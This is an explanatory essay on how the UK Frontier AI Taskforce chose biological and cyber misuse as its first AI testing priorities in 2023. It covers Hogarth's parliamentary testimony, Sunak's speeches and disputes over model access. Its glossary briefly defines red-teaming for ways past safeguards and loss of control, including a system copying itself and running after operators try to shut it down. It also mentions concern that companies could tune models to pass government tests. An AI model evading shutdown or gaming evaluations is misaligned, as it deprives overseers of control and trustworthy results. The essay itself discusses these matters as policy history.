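# How the UK Frontier AI Taskforce chose its first testing priorities in 2023

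## The taskforce and what it was asked to do

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a small unit in the UK government that spent the second half of 2023 building a team to test the most advanced AI systems for dangers. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, took its better-known name on 7 September, and became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the last day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. (The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025; both names shorten to AISI.)

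Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had less than five months between his appointment and the summit, and his team could not test for everything. Few people would have guessed from the taskforce's launch how the team would order its priorities. The team's top priority was the help AI might give to people planning biological attacks or cyberattacks. Chemical weapons and AI systems' ability to act on their own came next, along with smaller efforts on social harms and on safeguards, the measures companies build into or around a model to stop harmful use.

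### A remit in three parts

On 24 April 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million of start-up funding for the taskforce, which the government had first mentioned a month earlier in a review of its security and foreign policy. The UK government's launch press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, set out plans to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Foundation models are AI systems that are trained on huge volumes of text, images or other data and can serve many tasks; ChatGPT runs on one. The press release cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth, but did not mention biological attacks or cyberattacks.

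The April announcement mentioned safety repeatedly, and Donelan promised that the taskforce would prioritise "the safety and reliability of such systems". She argued that if AI worked safely, the public and businesses would trust it enough to adopt it with confidence. Safety later came to mean preventing misuse, such as someone using a model to plan an attack, and readers can easily mistake that for what the April announcement meant.

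The taskforce started with three jobs: researching safety, finding uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening the UK's own AI capability. Within weeks, the public emphasis moved to safety. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, on 12 June, Sunak (2023) presented the taskforce's £100 million as money for AI safety, and said it was more than any other government was devoting to it. He treated AI in public services as a separate strand of his strategy. He also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early or priority access to their models for research and safety.

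Six days later the government named Hogarth as chair. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, called safety research before the summit "a key focus" for the coming months and also promised to seize the technology's opportunities.

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, dated 7 September 2023, Hogarth described the mission as building a research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI", and said the taskforce had changed its name because of the risks there. For example, he wrote that a system that gets better at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and one that gets better at modelling biology could escalate biosecurity threats.

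The taskforce's formal remit had not changed. On 19 September, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the government told MPs that the taskforce would develop safety research, strengthen UK AI capability and deliver uses of frontier AI in the public sector. It also still described the £100 million as money to help the UK adopt safe AI. Sunak's comparison with other governments therefore counted the £100 million as safety funding even though it had three purposes, so the figure is a poor measure of what Britain spent on testing.

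### Who ran it, and with whom

The taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created earlier in 2023. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the department's Secretary of State. On 12 September, he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had also been instructed to build a research team quickly, so that the government could work out what guardrails the technology needed (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The post was unpaid and came on top of his day job. He also agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

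Ministers had promised a body with the agility and delegated authority of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. But the Treasury applied the same financial controls to the new taskforce as to the rest of DSIT. The department's most senior civil servant, the Permanent Secretary, answered for the spending, and DSIT ministers answered to Parliament. Its closeness to the Prime Minister set the taskforce apart. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came straight from running Sunak's domestic private office. Matt Clifford, who had advised on setting up the taskforce before Hogarth's appointment, was both vice-chair of its advisory board and Sunak's joint representative for the summit.

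That board had seven members by September. Three held national security posts: the director of GCHQ (the UK's signals intelligence agency), the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security, and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two more, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were prominent AI researchers. The other two were Clifford and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor.

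Technical staff were much harder to find. When Hogarth arrived in June, only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. He had three years' experience in the field and had put his PhD on hold in April to join. By 12 September Hogarth counted 10 people with real expertise. He preferred to measure progress in years of combined research experience, which rose from three in June to 50 by early September, and to 150 by 30 October according to the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). This is an odd measure, but it does show how little expertise there was at the start. The research team was still tiny when biology and cyber were chosen that summer, which is one reason to look closely at the outside organisations it took on as partners.

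### From taskforce to institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and the government published the institute's functions on 2 November, according to Donelan's letter to the Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). The institute's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), split up the taskforce's three-part remit. Safety research and testing went to the institute, while the search for public-sector uses and the work on UK capability stayed in DSIT as policy functions. Hogarth remained chair, and the taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff.

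The institute had no power to regulate. It would not certify any system as "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Its annual funding was to stay at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until 2030, provided it could show a continuing need for the money.

AISI stayed in DSIT until July 2026, when the UK government broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The same reorganisation created a new "AI Taskforce", whose brief covers growth and public-sector reform. It is separate from Hogarth's taskforce, although its brief looks much like the one ministers announced in April 2023.

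| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The government first mentions a taskforce, in its Integrated Review Refresh |
| 24 April 2023 | Sunak and Donelan launch the Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million |
| 12 June 2023 | Sunak presents the £100 million as AI safety funding and announces the companies' promise of access |
| 18 June 2023 | The government names Hogarth as chair |
| 7 September 2023 | The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce and publishes its first progress report |
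| 12 September 2023 | Hogarth tells the Lords committee which risks come first |
| Late October 2023 | The government publishes a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 30 October 2023 | The taskforce publishes its second progress report |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The Bletchley summit takes place; the taskforce gives its demonstrations on the first day and becomes AISI on the second |
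| February 2024 | AISI publishes a list of the tests it is developing |
| May 2024 | AISI publishes its first technical results |
| 14 February 2025 | AISI becomes the AI Security Institute |
| July 2026 | The government moves AISI from DSIT to the Cabinet Office |

### The vocabulary

*Frontier AI* was the government's preferred term in 2023. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. Because the definition depends on what is most advanced at the time, a model that counted in 2023 may not count later. DSIT gave the institute a wider scope that included specialised systems with a high potential for harm.

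An *evaluation* is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. A tester might set a model fifty hacking puzzles and count how many it solves. DSIT said explicitly that its evaluations had no pass mark. In *red-teaming*, experts probe a model for dangerous abilities or for ways past its safeguards. Ben Brooks of the company Stability AI told the Communications and Digital Committee about an event in Las Vegas in August 2023 where researchers sent models hundreds of thousands of messages to try to draw out unsafe behaviour.

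*Misuse* means harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool, such as a criminal who has a chatbot write code to break into a computer system. It often relies on a *dual-use capability*, one that can serve good or bad ends. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software helps both the engineer who wants to fix it and the thief who wants to exploit it. Misuse differs from *societal harms*, such as biased advice, because those can occur without a malicious user.

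*Uplift* is the extra ability that a person gains from an AI system compared with existing tools. For example, a chatbot gives uplift if it helps a novice correct a failed laboratory procedure that they couldn't have corrected with a search engine. Uplift is hard to measure because a frightening answer from a model is weak evidence of it until someone checks what the same person could have found without the model.

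*Autonomy* is a system's ability to carry out long series of actions with little human input. For example, an AI agent given a company's name might find a weak point in the company's network, write an attack and run it. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, Hogarth connected autonomy to misuse, writing that agents might help malicious people do things they previously couldn't. Autonomy also bears on *loss of control*, which is when people can no longer effectively direct or constrain an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself to other computers and keep running after its operators try to shut it down. Researchers call this ability autonomous replication.

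### Three meanings of "first priority"

Much confusion about the taskforce comes from treating three kinds of evidence as one.

Hogarth told the Lords committee on 12 September that the taskforce had "chosen to prioritise the national security risks up front," by which he meant cyber and biological risks. He added that it would start building capacity in other areas in parallel.

For the summit, the taskforce's researchers prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The taskforce listed these four areas without ranking them. The demonstrations had to cover the subject and hold the attention of visiting ministers, so they are weak evidence of where most of the staff's time was going. In particular, the list doesn't establish that societal harm mattered as much to the taskforce as misuse did.

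The written testing agenda first appeared in DSIT's founding paper for the institute, and AISI set it out in more detail in February 2024. It listed dual-use capabilities alongside societal impacts, safeguards and loss of control. DSIT said only that early evaluations would "likely" cover these areas, so the agenda was a plan rather than a record of tests.

Hogarth had publicly named cyber and biological risks by early September, roughly eight weeks before the demonstrations and the first written agenda. Those later lists can show whether the taskforce kept to its order of priorities, but not why it chose that order. Sunak had announced the summit before Hogarth took the job, so the summit could be the reason.

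## What Sunak said about AI risk in 2023

Sunak spoke about AI risk from May to November 2023, and he was much vaguer before the taskforce chose its priorities than afterwards. In May and June he talked about national security and "the most extreme risks of all" without naming biological weapons or cyberattacks. He named both in a speech on 26 October, six weeks after Hogarth had told the Lords committee that they were the taskforce's first priorities. The speech can't explain the choice, although his earlier statements might partly explain it.

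### The Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The statement gave no detail about the national security risks. The three men also agreed to work closely with the taskforce, but the statement records this in a passage about using AI to improve public services and mentions safety only in the next sentence.

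TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that, after some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his three visitors by turning to the risks of AI. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that he asked why the visitors had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to agree to let the government test models before release.

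Part of TIME's account doesn't fit the dates, because the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published the declaration on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Perhaps the three had already signed it and Sunak knew, or perhaps TIME's sources conflated two conversations. The joint statement doesn't mention access to models either, so the claim that Sunak secured it that day rests on TIME's reporting.

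The one-sentence declaration says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak shared it on Twitter and told broadcasters he wanted people to be reassured that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The declaration mentions pandemics only as a comparison for how severe the harm could be. It does not say that AI might help someone start one, and it does not mention cyberattacks, so nobody could have worked out a testing programme from it.

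Eight days after the experts' warning, the government announced the Bletchley summit and cited the warning in its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. The summit was to agree measures to "evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI", but someone still had to decide which risks those were.

### London Tech Week and the promise of access

On risk, Sunak said only that AI's pioneers were warning about threats to "our values and freedoms" and about extreme risks, in his London Tech Week speech on 12 June. He mentioned biology and cyber in the speech as industries in which Britain was strong.

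On stage with Hassabis that day, someone asked Sunak whether he believed AI posed an existential risk. *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* (Hughes, 2023) reported that he started with jobs and moved on to misuse by "bad actors". People had always used technology to do bad things, he said, and "we just need to be alert to that". He then came to "capability overhang", meaning that a technology can do things its creators did not envisage, and said this was where people talked about risks that some would call existential. So in June Sunak was treating misuse as the familiar part of the problem, though by October he would open his list of dangers with it.

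The companies promised "early or priority access", so a company could give the government priority without giving it access before the public. TIME reports that a small Downing Street team had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details.

The government then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. Researchers can study a model much more deeply with its weights than by typing questions into it. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting their weights from theft and feared that other governments would ask for them too. The government dropped the request once it was clear that the tests it wanted would work through a chat interface, and officials privately conceded that they should never have asked.

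The tests would therefore run on the companies' own computers, and some researchers worried that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves.

The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) had warned in June that, without a legal framework, the companies could influence how the government approached the safety of their products. The dispute over weights partly supports that warning, because the companies decided how deep the testing could go. The limits on access may also have shaped the taskforce's priorities. A tester needs only a text box to ask a model for help with a pathogen or malware, so such tests suited the access on offer. But TIME doesn't say whether officials chose those tests before they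 knew the limits.

### The Royal Society speech

By mid-October the government was pressing the same two concerns on other countries. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a draft summit communiqué dated 16 October. The draft raised particular concerns about AI's effect on cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm".

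Ten days later, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak publicly listed specific dangers, which he attributed to the risk papers the government was publishing that day. He said AI might help people build chemical or biological weapons. Terrorists might use it to spread fear and do greater damage, and criminals might use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely.

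Sunak didn't list the risks in the taskforce's order of priority. The taskforce had put cyberattacks at the top with biological attacks, but Sunak mentioned cyberattacks third, as a kind of crime, next to fraud. He put chemical weapons in his opening line, while the taskforce had them in its second tier. The UK government's press release for the speech, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, came closer to the taskforce's order. In it, the government said the summit would focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks or the design of bioweapons, and on loss of control.

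The list also differs from the others that Sunak gave or endorsed that year, including the one in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which he delivered a week later.

| Date | Occasion | Risks, in the order given |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Joint statement with the three companies | Disinformation; national security; existential threats |
| 12 June | London Tech Week, on stage | Jobs; misuse; unforeseen capabilities, perhaps existential |
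| 26 October | Royal Society | Chemical and biological weapons; terrorism; cyberattacks and other crime; loss of control |
| 2 November | Bletchley Park | Bias and misinformation; misuse; loss of control |

The other three start with everyday harms and end with the most extreme, which is a natural way to describe a range. Sunak did the same later in the October speech, when he said the new AI Safety Institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. The order in which he named risks is therefore weak evidence of what the researchers were working on.

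After raising loss of control in his speech, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full and immediately softened it. He said that people did not need to "be losing sleep over" this risk "right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported him as saying that AI risks in general were nothing to lose sleep over, but in the speech the reassurance comes straight after the passage on extinction, and he offered nothing similar about weapons or crime. Like the taskforce, he was treating misuse as a practical danger and loss of control as a remote one.

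If the speech and the taskforce's choice are connected, the taskforce probably influenced Sunak. Hogarth's progress report had linked better models to biological and cyber threats on 7 September, seven weeks before Sunak spoke. The spring statements came early enough to influence the choice, but they could have directed the taskforce only towards national security and extreme risks in general, though Sunak may have been more specific in private.

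Sunak called the risk unlikely but gave two reasons for acting on it. The consequences would be "incredibly serious", and many of the biggest developers were warning about it. The second reason is persuasive if the developers were speaking against their own interests. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, doubted their independence. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), she said that serious researchers, many of them women, had been raising the alarm for years, and that Sunak and others took an interest only when "powerful men with ties to big tech" did. She also thought the speech sounded a lot like the industry's views.

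The events of May and June fit her account of how Sunak's attention was won, but they don't show that the companies picked biology and cyber. There is also no evidence of a personal bargain. In 2025 ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, considered Sunak's paid advisory role at Anthropic. Its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that he had met the company once in office, at the May 2023 roundtable, and may have come across it at large events. The committee found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the job. Sunak said he would give the fee to a charity he and his wife had founded.

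### The case for testing by the state

Sunak concluded from these risks that the government should test advanced models itself and should not "rush to regulate" them. He said that the only people testing AI's safety were the organisations developing it, that these organisations didn't always understand what their models could become capable of, and that they were under pressure to build the best models fastest. He argued that the country should not rely on "them marking their own homework".

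Sunak's claim was wrong as stated. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham pointed out that companies hired outside consultants to test their systems. Mike Cook of King's College London said that many public organisations, interest groups and research labs also did such work.

Sunak's conclusion still holds after the correction, because a consultant hired by the company is not a very independent examiner. Wheeler herself wanted to go further than Sunak and make outside evaluation part of an approval process for releasing models. Kieran Zucker of the University of Leeds made the more damaging objection that Sunak had said companies should not mark their own homework, yet seemed content to let them keep doing it. The new institute would have no power to block a release, so a company could ignore a bad result.

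Sunak also argued that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". He didn't explain why, but one good practical reason is that a tester may need secret government information to judge whether a model's advice would really help someone make a weapon. According to TIME, the Downing Street team had asked whether it could move models onto government hardware secure enough to test them for classified knowledge.

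Wheeler replied that governments have conflicts of interest too. In the same speech, Sunak had promised that Britain would stay attractive to the industry and gain jobs from it. Her objection casts doubt on whether ministers would act on a danger, though not on the government's ability to find one. TIME's account of the dispute over model weights somewhat supports that doubt, since officials came away believing they had to keep the companies friendly.

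Sunak's argument also covers less than he wanted it to. He promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", starting with social harms such as bias. But secret intelligence is little use for finding out whether a chatbot gives biased advice, and university researchers can study that well. If the state's advantage lies in national security, it makes sense for a small government team to start with biological and cyber risks and leave much of the rest to others. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh disliked that prospect. He told the Science Media Centre that he expected the institute to focus "quite narrowly" on specific national security threats instead of serving citizens' broader interests. Sunak's argument is a good justification for the order of the taskforce's priorities, but he made it in late October, so it isn't evidence of how anyone reasoned in the summer.

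Sunak gave two reasons for not legislating early. He argued that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and he held, as "a point of principle", a standing presumption in favour of innovation. Testing can provide the missing understanding, but it can't determine how much weight innovation should get.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected the first reason. He said lawmakers could start from values, as they had with the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive and with anti-discrimination laws, which applied whatever the technology. This argument is convincing for bias and privacy but less helpful for biological misuse, where lawmakers would probably need to decide how much extra help to an attacker is too much. Governments had only just begun trying to measure that help.

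Other critics wanted governments to act sooner. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds argued that negotiations should start at once because international agreement would be so hard to reach. Wheeler said that governments shouldn't wait for evidence of harm, especially with open-source systems, whose use nobody can track. Sunak had some support from Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath, who thought it premature to regulate on the basis of "perceived existential threats" when researchers disagreed about them so much.

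Other politicians were already working on AI rules. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that the EU expected to finish its AI legislation by the end of the year and that President Biden signed an executive order on security standards on 30 October. According to Guernsey Press' *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), the opposition Labour Party wanted to require companies to report before training models above a certain capability threshold and to carry out safety tests under independent oversight.

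### The Bletchley agreement

On 2 November, at the end of the summit, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between companies and like-minded governments to work together on testing new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the text behind the announcement, commits them to much less. Ten companies, ten countries and the EU "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests for national security, safety and societal risks. Governments would "plan" to invest in testing. No company promised to hand over a particular model or to wait for the results. China, which had signed the summit's general declaration the day before, was not a party to the agreement.

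Sunak shifted his position on legislation that afternoon. He told reporters that "binding requirements will likely be necessary", according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), but that they should be based on evidence from the institute's tests. This is a better argument than the one he had made at the Royal Society, because it treats testing as preparation for a law. Its weakness is that, until there was a law, the institute could gather its evidence only if the companies cooperated. Sunak said that "so far" they were.

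AI companies cooperated unevenly over the next year. In a 2024 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, citing Politico, reported that only Google DeepMind had shared models with the AI Safety Institute (AISI) before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to do so. In May 2024 AISI said that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. By January 2025, TIME reported, the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

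Those three came from the companies whose leaders had met Sunak in May 2023, so all three companies eventually gave the kind of access he had announced. The public could not easily judge what the access achieved, because AISI often disclosed neither its results nor whether a company had acted on them. The United States has since made similar arrangements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let the US government evaluate companies' models before release.

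## What Ian Hogarth told Parliament about the order of work

Ian Hogarth gave his fullest explanation of the taskforce's priorities on 12 September 2023, 11 weeks into the job, when the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. His testimony is the most direct evidence of how the taskforce chose, because he ran it, he spoke soon after the decision, and he had to answer sceptical questions. But he was defending a decision he had already made. He didn't describe any meeting at which people compared biology with, say, disinformation, so his answers are better evidence of his reasons than of how his team weighed the alternatives.

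### The case for cyber and biology

Hogarth started with what he called "state capacity", the government's own ability to understand the technology. He said that over the previous decade, brilliant academics had left universities for private companies, where they could raise far more money. He objected to companies "marking their own homework", as Sunak did six weeks later. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a "system card" that summarised its safety tests and explained why the company thought release was appropriate. Hogarth thought this was an earnest effort but that governments couldn't keep relying on such documents.

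This is a case for testing any risk at all. He got from there to cyber and biological attacks over several answers to Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer who had run England's Covid test-and-trace service. Put in order, his argument went like this:

1. People working on the most advanced models were warning about cyberattacks and biological attacks.
2. If the taskforce waited, the result could be large-scale harm.
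3. The British state already had experts in defending the country against both.
4. A new team that tries to do everything at once tends to do nothing.
5. The summit was seven weeks away, and the taskforce had to deliver something concrete.

Hogarth said that people "inside the frontier community" had started to point to these problems, and that people were giving briefings on possibly serious increases in some national security risks. He didn't name any of these people or describe any findings, so the peers couldn't judge how good the warnings were. Another witness, Jean Innes, the incoming chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), gave him some independent support. She named mass disinformation, disruption to jobs, and large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks as short-term risks. She shared his worry about cyberattacks but didn't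 mention biological attacks, and her other two risks were societal harms.

Hogarth said the harm from failing to prepare for an attack "could be quite significant", without claiming that an attack was likely. That's a sensible way to think about rare disasters, but it applies to a lot of them. Loss of control over AI could be worse than a cyber or biological attack, so severity alone can't explain why the taskforce put those two risks ahead of it.

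The state's existing expertise helps explain this order. Britain had people who, in Hogarth's words, had "devoted their lives to protecting us from cyber and biological attacks", while companies had been trying to work out the security implications of their models without them. It had no comparable group of officials with long experience of runaway AI. Although an AI researcher may know how to get the best performance out of a model, a biosecurity specialist is more likely to know which step a would-be attacker can't manage alone.

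The institute's later tests show why a tester needs both kinds of knowledge. According to TIME, its staff didn't put classified information into models that ran on the companies' computers. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said they could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that gives detailed laboratory advice on that virus could do the same for a dangerous one. A tester has to know enough about both viruses to choose a fair substitute.

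The state also had some expertise in everyday harms. Innes told the Communications and Digital Committee that the Turing Institute had worked with the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, on guidance for explaining decisions made with AI. So existing expertise alone can't explain the order either. Together, severity and expertise come close to explaining the taskforce's choices. Unlike biased decisions, cyber and biological attacks could cause sudden, large-scale harm, and the government had more experts in them than in loss of control. Hogarth never combined the two points this way, but it's the most charitable reading of what he said.

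His remarks about focus and the summit explain why the list was short, but not why it included the risks it did. Someone who thought disinformation was the biggest danger could have made the same remarks. Hogarth did need a short list, because he had 10 experts and was competing for more with private companies that offered ten times the government's pay.

### What he meant by "a sequencing challenge"

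Harding asked Hogarth whether the taskforce was there to reduce risks "rather than catalysing opportunities for the UK". Hogarth said "not at all" and called it a sequencing challenge. Once the taskforce had got to grips with the dangers, he said, it could really start to think about the opportunities. "Sequencing challenge", his best-known phrase from the hearing, was therefore about risks and benefits, though people can easily take it as a comment on how different harms compare.

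He then said the taskforce had put national security risks first and would build capacity "around the other areas in parallel". He didn't say what those areas were. He may have meant AI in public services, harms such as bias, or both. When Harding asked about money straight afterwards, Hogarth said the researchers he was hiring would let the state assess "all kinds of risks", so he probably had other harms in mind too.

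If so, Hogarth was making quite a modest claim about urgency. He was telling Harding that her concerns could wait a little, not that they were unimportant.

I don't think the claim is harmless, because a small team's first choice affects its later ones. The people it hires to study cyberattacks will build tests for cyberattacks, and those tests will then be the easiest to extend. His promise to work on everything else "in parallel" is also hard to reconcile with his warning about doing everything at once, unless the parallel work stayed small. He didn't give a date or a condition for moving on to other risks, so nobody could have held him to the sequence.

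### The WannaCry example

Harding had pointed out that several members of the Communications and Digital Committee had spent six months on online safety, which was about protecting vulnerable people in everyday life as well as national security. Hogarth replied by citing WannaCry, a 2017 attack on the National Health Service (NHS) with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. He said it had caused £90 million of damage and shut down processes at more than 80 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Electronic Specifier's *Government tech tsar warns of AI cyber threat to NHS*, which reported an interview he gave to the Financial Times that month, put the cost at an estimated £92 million and the number of cancelled appointments at 19,000.

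This is a good reply to Harding. A patient whose appointment is cancelled because of a cyberattack has suffered an everyday harm, and probably doesn't care that the government classes it as a national security issue.

Hogarth also meant the WannaCry example to show how a new technology can change crime. He said cryptocurrencies had "enabled a new attack in the form of ransomware", and he worried that AI systems that write good software would do the same. But the attackers in 2017 had no large language model to help them, so WannaCry is evidence of how much damage a cyberattack can do, not of how much AI would add to it. A sceptic could even cite it as evidence that criminals don't need AI. Finding out whether AI would make such attacks worse would require measuring uplift.

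Hogarth also gave the peers no comparable example of a biological attack, although biology was the other half of his top priority. His case for it relied on briefings from unnamed people and on the general point that an AI good at manipulating biology could lower the barriers to an attack.

In the Financial Times interview, Hogarth compared the possible disruption to the NHS with both WannaCry and the Covid pandemic, although the pandemic was a far larger disaster that disrupted the health service for years. By 18 September, *AI robots capable of carrying out attack on NHS* (Lee, 2023), on Fox News, was describing the threat as "robots run by artificial intelligence", although Hogarth's argument was about software that writes code.

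### Harding on ethicists and a team of one discipline

Harding's sharpest question drew on an example the witnesses had raised. Innes had described how Britain dealt with in vitro fertilisation. The first birth was in 1978, and Parliament passed a law in 1990, after a report by a committee under Mary Warnock. That gave the country 12 years to think, which Innes said it would not have with AI. Hogarth said Britain had coped because it had so much public-sector and academic expertise in the technology.

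Harding replied that Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist. She was struck that the taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civic society. This was a good point because it bore directly on what Hogarth meant by capacity. If the embryo rules succeeded partly because a philosopher led the work, then a government needs other people as well as technical experts.

Hogarth asked for patience and said that more board members would follow. He also pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, the family doctor on the board, as someone who could give a front-line view of patients who arrive "having diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT". She did bring in a concern unrelated to weapons or hacking, but a doctor isn't an ethicist and can't represent civil society alone. Harding said Hogarth had answered her question, but still suggested that he reflect on the "broader sociocultural challenges".

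She returned to the subject after Hogarth said he was spending the money mainly on AI researchers. She said that great innovations happen where disciplines meet, and that she was struggling to see how a team of only AI researchers could build guardrails. Hogarth answered that he was bringing together AI researchers and national security experts, who had been working separately, and that this was "just the first concrete step".

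That's a fair reply to the charge of relying on a single discipline, but it doesn't do much to answer her earlier complaint about ethics. Security experts and AI researchers are well placed to study whether a model helps an attacker, but neither group is an obvious choice for studying whom a model treats unfairly. The staffing followed from the priority and would tend to reinforce it.

The institute's staff did become more varied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes its roughly 100 employees as a mix of "weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers", which Harding could hardly call a single discipline. But weapons inspectors and code breakers are still specialists in the kinds of danger that Hogarth put first.

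### Lawrence on defence and existing research

Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had earlier worked at Amazon, told the Communications and Digital Committee that he was "very supportive" of approaches like the taskforce. He then raised two objections that are more awkward for Hogarth than this support suggests.

Lawrence questioned where the taskforce sat. He accepted that security was a live issue but was "curious as to why we do not do this in the Ministry of Defence". The United States, he said, had recently set up a task force purely for defence under the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Since the previous September, he had advised working through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He was especially keen to work with Canada, which had deep expertise in AI, because the Americans could ignore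 Britain or Canada if either acted alone. He also suspected that a lot of defence work on AI was already under way.

Hogarth never answered this, because the chair went straight on to ask about his £100 million. He came closest when discussing the money, saying that to assess the risk a model poses to cybersecurity, you need people who know how to fine-tune models (train them further on a particular task) and extend what they can do. He seems to have thought that government already had security expertise but was short of frontier AI expertise. That's a reason to build an AI team and connect it to the security services, but not to put it in a science department, since the Ministry of Defence could have hired AI researchers too. A civilian department may have found it easier to recruit academics and win the companies' cooperation, but Hogarth didn't make that argument.

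Lawrence also said that he had chaired a group that fed ideas to the taskforce on DSIT's behalf, and that the group "did not have a defence idea", which he blamed on the difficulty of reaching people in the defence community. National security was therefore missing from the suggestions DSIT had sought from outside experts, so the idea must have reached Hogarth by another route. His own account of warnings from frontier researchers is consistent with that.

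Lawrence also objected that the government kept overlooking research it already paid for. He said he felt "a little annoyed" to hear about a lack of expertise, since he had been working with government for seven years. UKRI, the main public funder of research, had a budget of around £7 billion a year. It had put £30 million into a hub for trustworthy autonomous systems and had just announced another £30 million for responsible AI. He thought the taskforce was getting a lot of attention for quite a small investment by comparison.

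Hogarth didn't get to answer this either. I think the two men were partly talking about different things. Hogarth had said that DSIT employed only one machine learning researcher when he arrived, and Lawrence was an outside adviser, so both could be right. But Lawrence's complaint also affects the order of work. If university hubs were already studying whether AI was trustworthy and responsible, Hogarth could have said that the taskforce should do security because others had the rest covered. He didn't make that argument, though it would have been a better defence of his priorities than some of the ones he gave.

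Lawrence added that a central group of specialists can take in deep technical knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it to everyone else. How such a group selects its projects therefore matters a great deal, and he urged people to discuss it at length. The taskforce was such a group, and it had chosen its first projects within 11 weeks.

### The risks he left out

Hogarth didn't mention chemical weapons at the hearing, and he didn't give AI autonomy as a reason for any of the taskforce's work. Both ranked just below biology and cyber in its priorities, so his testimony explains the choice of biology and cyber much better than the choice of these two.

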